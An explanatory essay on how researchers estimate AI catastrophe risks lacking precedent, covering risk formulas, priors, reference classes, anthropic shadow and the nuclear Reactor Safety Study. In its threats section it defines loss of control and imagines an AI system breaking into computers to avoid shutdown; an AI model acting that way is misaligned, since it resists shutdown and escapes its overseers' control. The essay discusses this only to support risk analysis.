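# Estimating AI risks that have no historical precedent

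## What does a risk estimate consist of, and which AI risks are at issue?

Estimating a risk means working out how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, usually so that someone can decide whether to accept it. Insurers do this to set premiums, and safety engineers do it to decide whether a reactor or an aircraft is fit to run. Both start from counts of past events where they can. Catastrophes that advanced AI systems might cause, or help people cause, have few or no precedents, so researchers have begun to build risk models instead. A risk model sets out explicitly how a hazard leads to harm and estimates how likely and how severe that harm is.

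The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced systems to model risks using "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code does not define those methods and that specialists have not agreed on them. The law is more specific about the size of harm. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

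### Three questions

Researchers have borrowed their definition of AI risk from two consultants who worked on nuclear safety. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed that asking about a risk means asking what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be if it did happen.

The answer to the first question is a scenario, meaning one specified chain of events from a hazard to a harm. Put a likelihood and a level of damage beside it and the result is a triplet. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gave the example of a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01%, whose consequences include $100,000 of damage, two injuries and a spoiled reputation. The risk, on this definition, is the whole list of triplets:

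R = {(scenario, likelihood, damage)}, for every scenario that matters.

Sorting the list of scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities from the worst downwards produces a curve. For any level of damage, the curve gives the chance of suffering at least that much.

One objection is that nobody can list every scenario, and that the ones to worry about are those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this and added a row for "other" scenarios. They proposed to estimate its probability like any other, using the fact that nothing of the kind has happened yet. That fact is useful evidence in an industry with decades of operation, but much less useful for AI, because developers replace their systems so quickly that a year without incidents with one model is weak evidence about its successor.

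Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished risk from hazard, which is merely a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in the *Queen Elizabeth*.

### The working formula

Engineers often compress the list of triplets into one number. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, gives the common version: the probability of an undesired event, generally per year, multiplied by its consequences, so that the answer comes out in a unit such as euros per year. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a form with three terms. Their organisation, SaferAI, works on AI risk management, and they built the method mainly on cyberattacks. In plain words:

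expected annual harm = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

For deliberate attacks they split the first term again, into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes.

As an invented example, suppose 20 criminal groups each try a certain kind of attack 5 times a year, which makes 100 attempts. The attackers enter the victim's network in half of their attempts, spread inside it in one-fifth of those cases, and do the damage in one-fifth of the cases where they spread. The probability that an attempt succeeds is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%, which gives 2 successful attacks a year on average. If each costs its victim $3 million, the expected annual harm is $6 million.

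If the attackers use AI, the number of groups might rise from 20 to 30, the attempts per group from 5 to 10, the chance of success from 2% to 3%, and the average loss from $3 million to $4 million. The 300 attempts would then be expected to produce 9 successes and $36 million in harm. That is six times the original $6 million, although no input more than doubled. The $6 million is the baseline risk, which is the risk of the scenario when no AI system is used. The improvement AI brings to the attackers' success, speed or reach is the uplift.

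Multiplying averages gives the right average only if the terms do not vary together. They may well vary together here, since an attack that works more often should attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not yet capture this link.

Kaplan and Garrick had a more basic objection to the single number. They thought it misleading to describe risk as "probability times consequence", because the product makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. The invented attackers without AI have an expected cost of $6 million a year, and so does a threat with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $60 billion loss. Hardly anyone would treat the two alike, least of all an insurer. Expected harm is a useful summary of losses that recur every year, but for catastrophes a reader also needs at least some of the curve. Murray and colleagues therefore aim for statements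 of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage".

### Chance, ignorance and the meaning of "2%"

There are two kinds of uncertainty about that $6 million. Even if everyone knew that there would be 100 independent attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, the number of successes would still vary from year to year. About 13% of years would have none, and about 5% would have five or more. This is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance and can't be removed by further study.

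In practice, nobody knows that the figure is 2%. It might be 0.5%, which would make the expected harm $1.5 million, or 8%, which would make it $24 million. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and better evidence can reduce it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that uncertainty about advanced AI is largely of this kind. Historical data are missing, and outside researchers often lack access to the systems. Even the developers have no full blueprint, because they train a model on data instead of designing its parts.

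Murray and colleagues compute their ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing many random values for each uncertain input to obtain a distribution for the result. The draws represent only what experts do not know about an average and leave out chance variation from year to year. The ranges therefore show how wrong the average might be, and losses in a really bad year could fall well outside them. Murray and colleagues say the method probably underestimates total risk where a few enormous losses dominate, and they recommend modelling such extremes separately.

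The word "probability" is also ambiguous. A probability of 2% can mean a long-run frequency, where over many similar attempts 2 in 100 succeed, or a degree of belief, which is how confident someone is given their evidence. Statisticians have argued over the two meanings for centuries. Kaplan and Garrick accepted both and named them separately, calling the first "frequency" and the second "probability".

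They connected the two by imagining a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons, well mixed, from which someone draws one blindfolded. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have that the number drawn will be 632 or lower. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 chance of winning tomorrow has therefore said something definite, even though the race happens only once. Kaplan later used a mission to Mars as an example of a one-off event.

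The two readings can be combined. A person who is unsure of the long-run frequency can spread their belief over possible frequencies, for example by putting most of it between 0.5% and 8%. Kaplan and Garrick preferred this form, and it fits the cyberattack case well. It fits less well when the event could happen only once. If humanity permanently lost control of its AI systems, there would be no second trial, and a long series of such worlds exists only as a thought experiment, so a probability for that event can only be a degree of belief.

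Kaplan and Garrick did not consider such a number arbitrary, because they held that two rational people with exactly the same evidence must arrive at the same one. But their claim is about ideal reasoners. Real experts can read the same briefing and disagree, so anyone who relies on their judgement needs a fixed procedure for collecting it.

### The threats

The risks at issue are three of the four kinds of systemic risk from advanced AI listed in the EU code. The fourth, harmful manipulation, is outside the scope that Jackson and colleagues set for their study.

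An AI-enabled cyberattack is an attack on computer systems that uses AI for some or all of its steps. The aim may be to steal data, extort money with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) or disable critical infrastructure such as a power grid. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, found strong evidence that criminal and state-sponsored groups already use AI this way. It left open whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, since attacks may rise for other reasons and better detection can look like an increase.

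An AI-enabled CBRN attack uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that AI helped the attacker to obtain, build or deploy. Bengio and colleagues deal with chemical and biological weapons. They are concerned that AI lowers the expertise an attacker needs, by explaining procedures and troubleshooting the ones that fail. Some experts they cite reply that novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out the laboratory work.

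Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and regaining control is hard or impossible. According to Bengio and colleagues, it can happen only if AI systems have the capabilities to undermine control, have a propensity to use them that way, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour in time.

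The working formula suits the first two threats better than the third. Cyberattacks and CBRN attacks involve human attackers who make attempts and could also do so without AI, so there is a baseline for comparison. Loss of control may involve no attacker, and Murray and colleagues note that it has no baseline in the ordinary sense. The categories also overlap. An AI system that broke into computers to avoid being shut down would count as both a cyberattack and loss of control, so adding the two totals would count it twice.

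### Why a capable system is only a source of risk

Most of the numbers that developers publish about dangerous AI measure capabilities, meaning what a system can do in a test. For instance, Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That figure is alarming, but it is not by itself a measure of risk.

But the troubleshooting result bears on only one term in the formula, the probability that an attempt at a biological weapon succeeds. Better troubleshooting could raise that probability at the steps where troubleshooting is the obstacle. The number of people who would try and the number of deaths if they succeeded remain unknown. Safeguards may also stop the model from answering these people. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output.

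According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many company safety policies nevertheless concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, with less systematic attention to the setting in which people use it and to its affordances (the tools and access it has). The focus on capabilities is defensible because developers can test them before release, while attackers' intentions are mostly hidden, and because the other terms hardly matter if a model truly cannot help with any step of an attack. A low score on a test that really drew out the model's best performance can therefore come close to settling whether the model poses a risk, but a high score still leaves the other terms to be estimated. It is also unsafe to clear capabilities one at a time because, as Murray and colleagues observe, two that are harmless separately may be dangerous in combination.

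### Where the numbers can come from

Jackson and colleagues sort the evidence for a risk model into historical, experimental and expert.

Historical evidence consists of records of what has happened. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses records up to the end of August 2026 from the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The paper rates misuse and crime as an area with many incidents, rapid growth, and strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud. Such records are the natural source for a baseline but are poorer evidence of uplift, because databases of incidents and software flaws often leave out what the AI contributed.

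Experiments measure what AI systems, or people using them, can do under controlled conditions. Bengio and colleagues report that, in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, one AI system working on its own found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. This result is solid evidence about one step of an attack, but much weaker evidence about a whole attack. They add that results from tests in which the AI can read the source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code is hidden.

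Expert evidence is the judgement of people who know the field. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from around the world. In a Delphi study, participants answer a survey in rounds and can revise their views between rounds. Expert judgement is attractive because it can address questions for which no record or experiment exists, but it is slow and expensive to gather and prone to bias. Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to calibrate on, so the method is weakest where other evidence is lacking.

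Murray and colleagues use all three in a working model. They take baseline figures from past cases where they can, use test scores as indirect evidence of what an AI system could add, and then ask experts how much a given score should change each number in the chain. Weighing and combining such different sources in a principled way is still an open problem, according to Jackson and colleagues.

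## Why can past events not supply the probabilities?

Counting past events works well for some harms. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of the most advanced AI, contrasts these risks with liver damage from medicines. Doctors can identify a case of liver damage from laboratory tests or a scan, hospitals record it, and researchers can pool the records to learn how often a given dose causes it. The result is frequency data, a count of events over a known exposure.

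That method needs enough cases, a drug that stays the same, past patients who resemble the next one, and a way to tell whether the drug caused the harm. For AI catastrophes, none of these conditions fully holds, and the problem is much worse for some threats than for others.

### Four years without a catastrophe

Suppose people have used a type of AI system for four years, roughly the time since ChatGPT appeared, and no catastrophe has followed. Dividing zero events by four years gives a probability of zero. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a frequentist may accept that answer, while a Bayesian, who starts from a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in, will arrive at a probability above zero.

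A more careful frequentist asks which probabilities the clean record rules out. If the yearly probability is p and the years are independent, the chance of four clean years is (1 − p)⁴. Setting that chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53.

This 53% is the 95% upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. A risk that high would produce four clean years only one time in twenty, and by the usual standard four clean years can't rule out any lower risk. Medical researchers who try a new therapy on a few patients have the same problem. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a simple formula for such cases, partly because it lets the researcher choose a different level of confidence. At 90% confidence, the limit for four clean years is 44%, which is hardly more useful.

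To get a single number instead of a limit, a Bayesian has to choose a prior. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) discusses the two standard choices for an unbroken run. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, which gives (events + 1) / (years + 2), or 1/6 here. The prior that Harold Jeffreys recommended in 1946 puts more weight near 0 and 1, which gives (events + ½) / (years + 1), or 1/10.

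Neither prior assigns any probability to the event being impossible. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes priors from the early 1930s that do. If someone assigns one-third of their belief to "never", one-third to "always", and spreads the rest evenly over the probabilities in between, four years without the event lower the estimate for the next year to 1/36.

| Method | After 4 clean years | After 1,000 clean years |
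|---|---|---|
| Past frequency | 0 | 0 |
| One-third each on "never", "always" and "in between" | 2.8% | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Jeffreys prior | 10% | 1 in 2,002 |
| Laplace's rule | 17% | 1 in 1,002 |
| 95% upper limit | 53% | about 1 in 330 |

After a thousand years, the choice of prior still changes the answer, but every row describes a rare event. After only four years, the answer depends almost entirely on that choice. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), which reviewed 67 published estimates, made the same point about human extinction. In most sciences a poor prior does little harm because data soon correct it, but the prior matters far more where evidence is sparse. Even the unit of time changes the result. If the same four years are counted as 48 months, Laplace's rule puts the chance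 of a catastrophe in the coming year at about 20% instead of 17%.

Very low risks need much longer records. By the statistical rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate is probably below 1 in 500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, adds that the rule can overstate the frequency of an unseen side effect, so the limit makes a poor estimate.

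Ruling out a catastrophe rate of one in a million per year by this method would require observing about three million system-years without a catastrophe, where a system-year is one system running for one year. Aviation has a similar problem. According to Murray and colleagues, the American regulator requires that failures that prevent continued safe flight occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,155 aircraft-years. Confirming that by counting alone would take about 340,000 aircraft-years without such a failure.

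Three million copies of one AI model running for a year add three million system-years to this record on paper, but the rule of three assumes independent trials. Copies of one model share their flaws, so an input that defeats one may defeat them all. The number of trials also depends on the event being estimated. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that a harm can look improbable per interaction and still be likely to happen to somebody during the year. For a catastrophe that strikes a whole society, there is one society to observe, so each year of waiting adds only one year to the record.

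### The systems keep changing

All of these formulas assume that the yearly probability stays the same. Suppose it instead doubles each year, from 1% to 2%, 4% and 8%. The chance of getting through those four years without a catastrophe is 86%, so a clean record is to be expected. Yet the risk in the fifth year is 16%, compared with an average of under 4% over the first four.

Jackson and colleagues list rapid growth in capabilities among the features that set AI apart from older safety-critical industries, because an improvement in the underlying technology can shift the risks suddenly. They also report increasing trouble tracking this growth with benchmarks that have become saturated, meaning that systems score so close to the maximum that the results no longer tell them apart. Murray and colleagues had to pick benchmarks on which the best models still scored well below the maximum. They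 also expected evidence from more thorough exercises, such as trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI, to go out of date quickly because it concerns one particular model.

Cybersecurity already had a method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, for turning records into expected losses. It splits a risk into the frequency of threats, the vulnerability of the target and the size of the loss. Jackson and colleagues consider it the most mature attempt to bring an insurer's methods to the field. But they object that its designers had human attackers in mind, whose abilities change slowly, and that it cannot represent an AI system whose new skills make an old software flaw easier to exploit.

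Actuaries routinely correct for changing rates, but they need enough events to fit the trend, and four counts of zero are compatible with a risk that is flat, falling or doubling every year. The rate could also change for the better. Beard and colleagues suspect that estimates which assume "business as usual" generally overstate future risk, because they leave out the technology and regulation that people will introduce in response.

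### Which past cases are similar enough?

To estimate a probability from past events, an analyst needs a reference class, the group of past cases to which the new one is compared. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor use car insurance to explain why choosing one is difficult. An insurer might start with all the drivers in a customer's city and then narrow the group by age or type of car, but no group is the correct one. The choice may change the estimate by perhaps 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

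With AI, the choice of reference class can change the estimate much more. Laplace's rule gives very different chances that AI causes human extinction in the coming year, depending on which of three classes is used. The four years since ChatGPT give 1/6. The 70 years since the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, where the field got its name, give 1/72. The roughly 200,000 years for which *Homo sapiens* has survived every hazard give about 1 in 200,000. The largest estimate is more than 30,000 times the smallest. None of these is a serious estimate, but there is an argument for each class. The first is limited to systems with the relevant abilities, the second covers the whole history of AI, and the third is the only one with a long record.

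The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has defended using reference classes even for events that look unique. His example is Greece's departure from the euro ("Grexit"), which many people expected in 2015. No country had ever left the eurozone, but a forecaster could still treat the case as a failed negotiation, a state withdrawing from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they consider extinction from AI much more unusual than Grexit. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

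This seems right for extinction. It is much less convincing for an AI-assisted ransomware attack, for which earlier ransomware attacks are an obvious class.

People who agree on how to use the past can still arrive at very different numbers. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on enhanced influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both took the chance that a worker becomes infected and multiplied it by the chance that containment then fails. The results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

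### When nobody would be left to keep the record

A catastrophe that kills everyone leaves no one to record it, so people will never find one in their past, however common such catastrophes are. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that historical frequencies therefore underestimate the probability of any disaster that could have wiped out humanity or its ancestors. The "shadow" is the set of histories that no one could have survived to observe.

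Ćirković and colleagues' main example is a volcanic eruption that could end the human species. They suppose that it has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 such planets, the volcano would erupt on 500, and the inhabitants of 50 of those would survive. Together with the 500 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 550 with someone to check the record, and only 50 of them, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. The true probability of 50% is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, so they concluded that the historical record deserves no confidence for events that would certainly kill everyone.

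They used this to attack a well-known argument about particle colliders. Two physicists had reasoned that colliders must be safe because cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. But if cosmic rays had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to make the argument. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* by using the ages of planets. If catastrophes often sterilised whole regions of the cosmos, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this, they estimated that the rate of such events is below one in a billion per year.

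Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the whole idea. He accepts that 5.5 is what survivors should expect to find in the record if they already know that the probability is 50%. But survivors actually know the record and want to estimate the probability. They also know that they have survived, which is evidence that eruptions are rare. That evidence pushes the estimate down, while the bias in the survivors' record pushes it up, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel. The observed frequency is therefore a good guide to the probability if the record is long enough.

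Thomas compares the situation to a man who flips a coin to learn whether it is fair while his dog watches. The dog sometimes barks at heads, but this time it happens to stay silent. Once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence. Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's geological record but whose life never depended on Earth's volcanoes. She has practically the same evidence as a human geologist, and he sees no reason for her to reach a different estimate.

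One reply is that people can't learn anything from their own survival, because they could never have observed the alternative. *Against Anthropic Shadow* challenges this with a version of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives and has to play again with either gun. If the player could learn nothing from surviving, keeping the gun and swapping it would be equally good plans. But planning to keep it gives about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while planning to swap gives about 1 in 1,000. The post concludes that the reply works only if there are many inhabited planets and people compare themselves solely with observers at the same point in their own planet's history, a choice it describes as arbitrary.

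The objections are persuasive, but the dispute hardly matters for AI. Four years without extinction are no evidence about the risk of extinction if Ćirković and colleagues are right, and weak evidence if Thomas is right. On Thomas's view, those years favour a yearly risk of 1% over one of 50% by about 15 to 1, but they favour 0.01% over 1% by only 1.04 to 1, and the serious disagreements are about risks this small. The dispute also doesn't apply to most AI catastrophes, because they would leave plenty of survivors to record them.

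### What did the AI contribute?

Even a well-documented attack may be useless for estimating uplift if nobody knows what AI did in it. Jackson and colleagues report that incident records often omit which tools the attackers used and what abilities the AI system showed. Databases of software vulnerabilities have the same gap, even where other sources have confirmed that AI was involved. Participants in their workshop also complained that developers publicise good results but not failures, and that estimates of the damage from incidents vary widely between sources. This makes it hard to check whether a risk model would have predicted past losses.

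Jackson and colleagues also expect the baseline, meaning how well attackers do without AI, to become steadily harder to determine as attackers build AI into their work in ways that outsiders can't see.

Unrecorded use of AI can make its effect on attacks look smaller than it is. Suppose that attackers succeed in 2% of attempts without AI and 4% with it, so AI doubles their success rate. An analyst collects a comparison group of attacks with no recorded use of AI, but the attackers secretly used it in 40% of them. The group's success rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 4%, or 2.8%. AI then appears to multiply success by about 1.4 instead of 2, and its effect will look even smaller as more attackers adopt it.

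An analyst could use attacks from before 2022, when few criminals had useful AI, as a baseline, but it would be out of date because both defences and targets have changed since. Jackson and colleagues think the only way to measure uplift may be to recruit people and compare those who have AI with those who don't. However, the participants would be volunteers doing set tasks, not criminals.

### Cybercrime, CBRN attacks and loss of control

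Cybercrime has by far the richest record. Murray and colleagues could build their baseline from it, and they had a cybersecurity expert check the result. As a test, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with their stated reasons, and he objected to all three. One reviewer is a small sample, but the test suggests that people in this field know enough about ordinary attacks to recognise a wrong number. Murray and colleagues also cite an analysis of attacks involving AI that drew on more than 12,000 cases. But they judged reports of AI incidents too scarce for a robust estimate of uplift, and thought the reports might not show how newer models would behave. Records of everyday crime are also less useful for estimating the probability of a catastrophic attack.

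Very few CBRN attacks by terrorists have caused mass casualties. Murray and colleagues treat the lack of biological attacks in recent years as an upper bound on the risk. By the formula used above, ten years without one would put the 95% limit at 26% a year. That is evidence against the claim that AI has already made such attacks common. But it can't distinguish a yearly risk of 5% from one of 0.05%, and it applies only to the models that terrorists could have used during those ten years.

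Large-scale loss of control over AI has never happened, and it has no earlier non-AI version whose rate could be used to estimate its probability. The AI incidents of 2026 are at most precursors, events that go part of the way to a disaster without reaching it.

### The case for using old records anyway

Some researchers think AI resembles earlier technologies closely enough for history to be informative. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) pairs each of the catastrophic risks it covers with a historical precedent and describes the similarities and differences. Such comparisons are sensible because a precedent can reveal a route to harm that an analyst had missed, or a safeguard that once worked, even if it can't supply a rate.

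Beard and colleagues describe two ways to estimate the probability of an event without precedent. One is to extrapolate from smaller events of the same kind. This works well for asteroids, and even Narayanan and Kapoor accept it there, because astronomers have data on thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects them to large ones. Researchers have applied the same idea to deaths from biological warfare and terrorism by assuming that attacks become rarer in a regular way as they get larger.

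The estimate depends heavily on how quickly attacks become rarer as the number of deaths increases. Suppose that an attack that kills at least 10 people happens once a year. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack ten times rarer, one that kills at least 10,000 should happen once in 1,000 years. If each increase makes it only five times rarer, it should happen once in 125 years. It is hard to tell these two rates apart from a short record. A catastrophe caused by AI might also happen in a different way from small incidents, not just on a larger scale.

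The other approach is to break the unprecedented event into steps that do have precedents and multiply their probabilities. One researcher cited by Beard and colleagues estimated the chance of nuclear war this way, using four steps that begin with a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Many steps of an AI-enabled attack also have precedents. Criminals break into networks and victims pay ransoms whether or not AI is involved, and old records show a good deal about how often this happens. But they don't show how much those frequencies change when the attacker has a capable AI system, or how likely one step is to follow another when the whole sequence has never occurred.

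## What did nuclear power, spaceflight and biodefence do without accident records?

Long before AI, engineers had to estimate the chance of a chain of events that had never occurred. In 1957, when the US Congress was deciding how to insure nuclear power plants, no commercial plant was running yet. A government study estimated that a worst-case accident would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) relied on a poll of experts for the probability, which came to around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

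In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to produce a better estimate of the risk of reactor accidents. He had 60 people, three years and about $4 million. The AEC's successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known by its report number, WASH-1400. American reactors of the kind it covered had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only meltdown rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year.

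### Fault trees and event trees

Rasmussen's team borrowed two methods from the Defense Department and NASA. One of them, the fault tree, starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes. In the study's example, the failure is a loss of electric power to a reactor's emergency equipment. The equipment needs alternating current to run and direct current for its controls, so losing either counts as a loss of power. Engineers call this an OR gate, and the probabilities roughly add. If each supply has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance of losing power is about 0.002.

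Whole supplies usually fail too rarely to provide useful statistics, so the analyst looks at what would make them fail. Alternating current comes from the public grid or, if that fails, from diesel generators on the site. It is lost only if both fail, so the analyst joins the two failures with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. With invented figures of 1 in 50 for the grid and 1 in 20 for the diesels, the probability of losing both is 1 in 1,000. The analyst keeps breaking failures down until every branch ends in an event with a track record, such as a pump failure, a valve failure or a worker's mistake.

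An event tree runs the other way, from an initial fault to its possible outcomes. The study estimated that a small cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. This example combines that estimate with the 0.002 chance, given above, of losing power and an assumed 1-in-100 chance that the emergency pumps fail even when they have power.

| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Per million reactor-years |
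|---|---|---|
| Power fails and the core melts | 0.001 × 0.002 | 2 |
| Power works, the pumps fail and the core melts | 0.001 × 0.998 × 0.01 | 10 |
| Power and pumps both work | 0.001 × 0.998 × 0.99 | 988 |

The chance of a meltdown that starts this way is 12 in a million per reactor-year, or about 1 in 83,000. Analysts repeat the calculation for every other initial fault and add up the results to get the total chance of a meltdown.

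The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that 1 in 10 grid failures comes from a flood that also disables the diesel generators. The chance of losing alternating current then rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2.9 in 1,000, even though the grid fails no more often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the argument over WASH-1400 was largely about whether the team had found enough of them.

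### One meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years

The team put the total probability of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. With the 100 reactors the country expected to have by 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. The study estimated that most meltdowns would kill nobody, and that an accident at one of the 100 plants would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, as often as a meteorite would.

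A few hundred reactor-years were too few to show how often most parts fail, so the team took most of its component data from fossil-fuel power stations, chemical works and similar plants. Specialists then raised the failure rates for parts that would have to work in radiation or hot steam. The team expressed the rates as ranges, with the top typically 10 or 100 times the bottom, and in a few cases 1,000 times. It then combined the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation.

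The method also showed which faults mattered most. Breaks in the smallest class of pipe, up to two inches across, contributed about seven times as much to the chance of a meltdown as breaks in the largest. Another finding was useful whether or not the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was right. In one of the two reactors the team studied in detail, the main route to a large release of radioactivity was the failure of a pair of valves that nobody was testing separately. If the first stuck open, no one would notice until the second failed too. Monthly tests would make this accident about 20 times less likely, and within three years the operators of the reactors concerned had dealt with the problem.

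### The Lewis review

The AEC had a reason to want a low risk estimate. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short official history, says AEC officials hoped to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. After a long controversy, the NRC appointed seven outsiders to review the original study under the physicist Harold Lewis, and deliberately included both critics and defenders.

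Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the study's method sound but its execution poor. They could not tell whether its estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, because there were errors in both directions. The study's team had given too little weight to common-cause failures, but had also ignored the ability of trained staff to improvise in an emergency. The reviewers were sure that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty. They thought its claimed error range of a factor of five was too narrow, though they could not say by how much.

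Their worst example was a calculation of the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail together. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the chance that three do is 1 in a trillion (10⁻¹²). The team took this as its lower bound. For an upper bound it assumed that when one rod fails, all of them fail 1% of the time, which gives 1 in a million (10⁻⁶). It then took the geometric mean:

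√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or 1 in a billion.

An ordinary average of the same two bounds is about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times as high. The evidence gave no reason to prefer either kind of average, and nobody believed the lower bound. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They advised analysts with so little data to give only a range.

The reviewers were more relaxed about expert judgement. Critics had complained that many inputs were just opinions, and the reviewers replied that opinions can be accurate when people have plenty of experience. The final odds at a racetrack, for example, match the results closely over time. The experts on Rasmussen's team had judged single steps that resembled things they had seen, rather than guessing the chance of a meltdown directly. The reviewers worried about judgement only where there was no experience at all, such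 as when estimating the chance that a reactor's main steel vessel would burst.

The group wrote that it is impossible to prove that a fault tree or an event tree is complete. An analyst can only give good reasons for thinking that the missing branches add little risk. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had shown how hard that is, because it disabled several safety systems that engineers had thought were independent. A reader of WASH-1400 would not have identified fire as an important cause of accidents. Most of the group still thought it unlikely that missing sequences would raise the total tenfold. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

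Lewis summed up the verdict in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, saying that the study's findings might be right but there was no way to measure whether they were. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, the part most people had read.

### Three Mile Island and the count of melted cores

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the pumps that fed water to its steam generators. A relief valve opened and then stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactivity.

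WASH-1400 had ranked small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error among the important causes of reactor accidents. Six months before a major accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect that ranking. According to the NRC, the accident kept WASH-1400 from becoming irrelevant.

The accident did, however, cast doubt on the estimate of 1 in 20,000. American plants had run for perhaps 400 reactor-years by then. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was only 2%. At the pessimistic end of the stated range, 1 in 4,000, it was about 10%.

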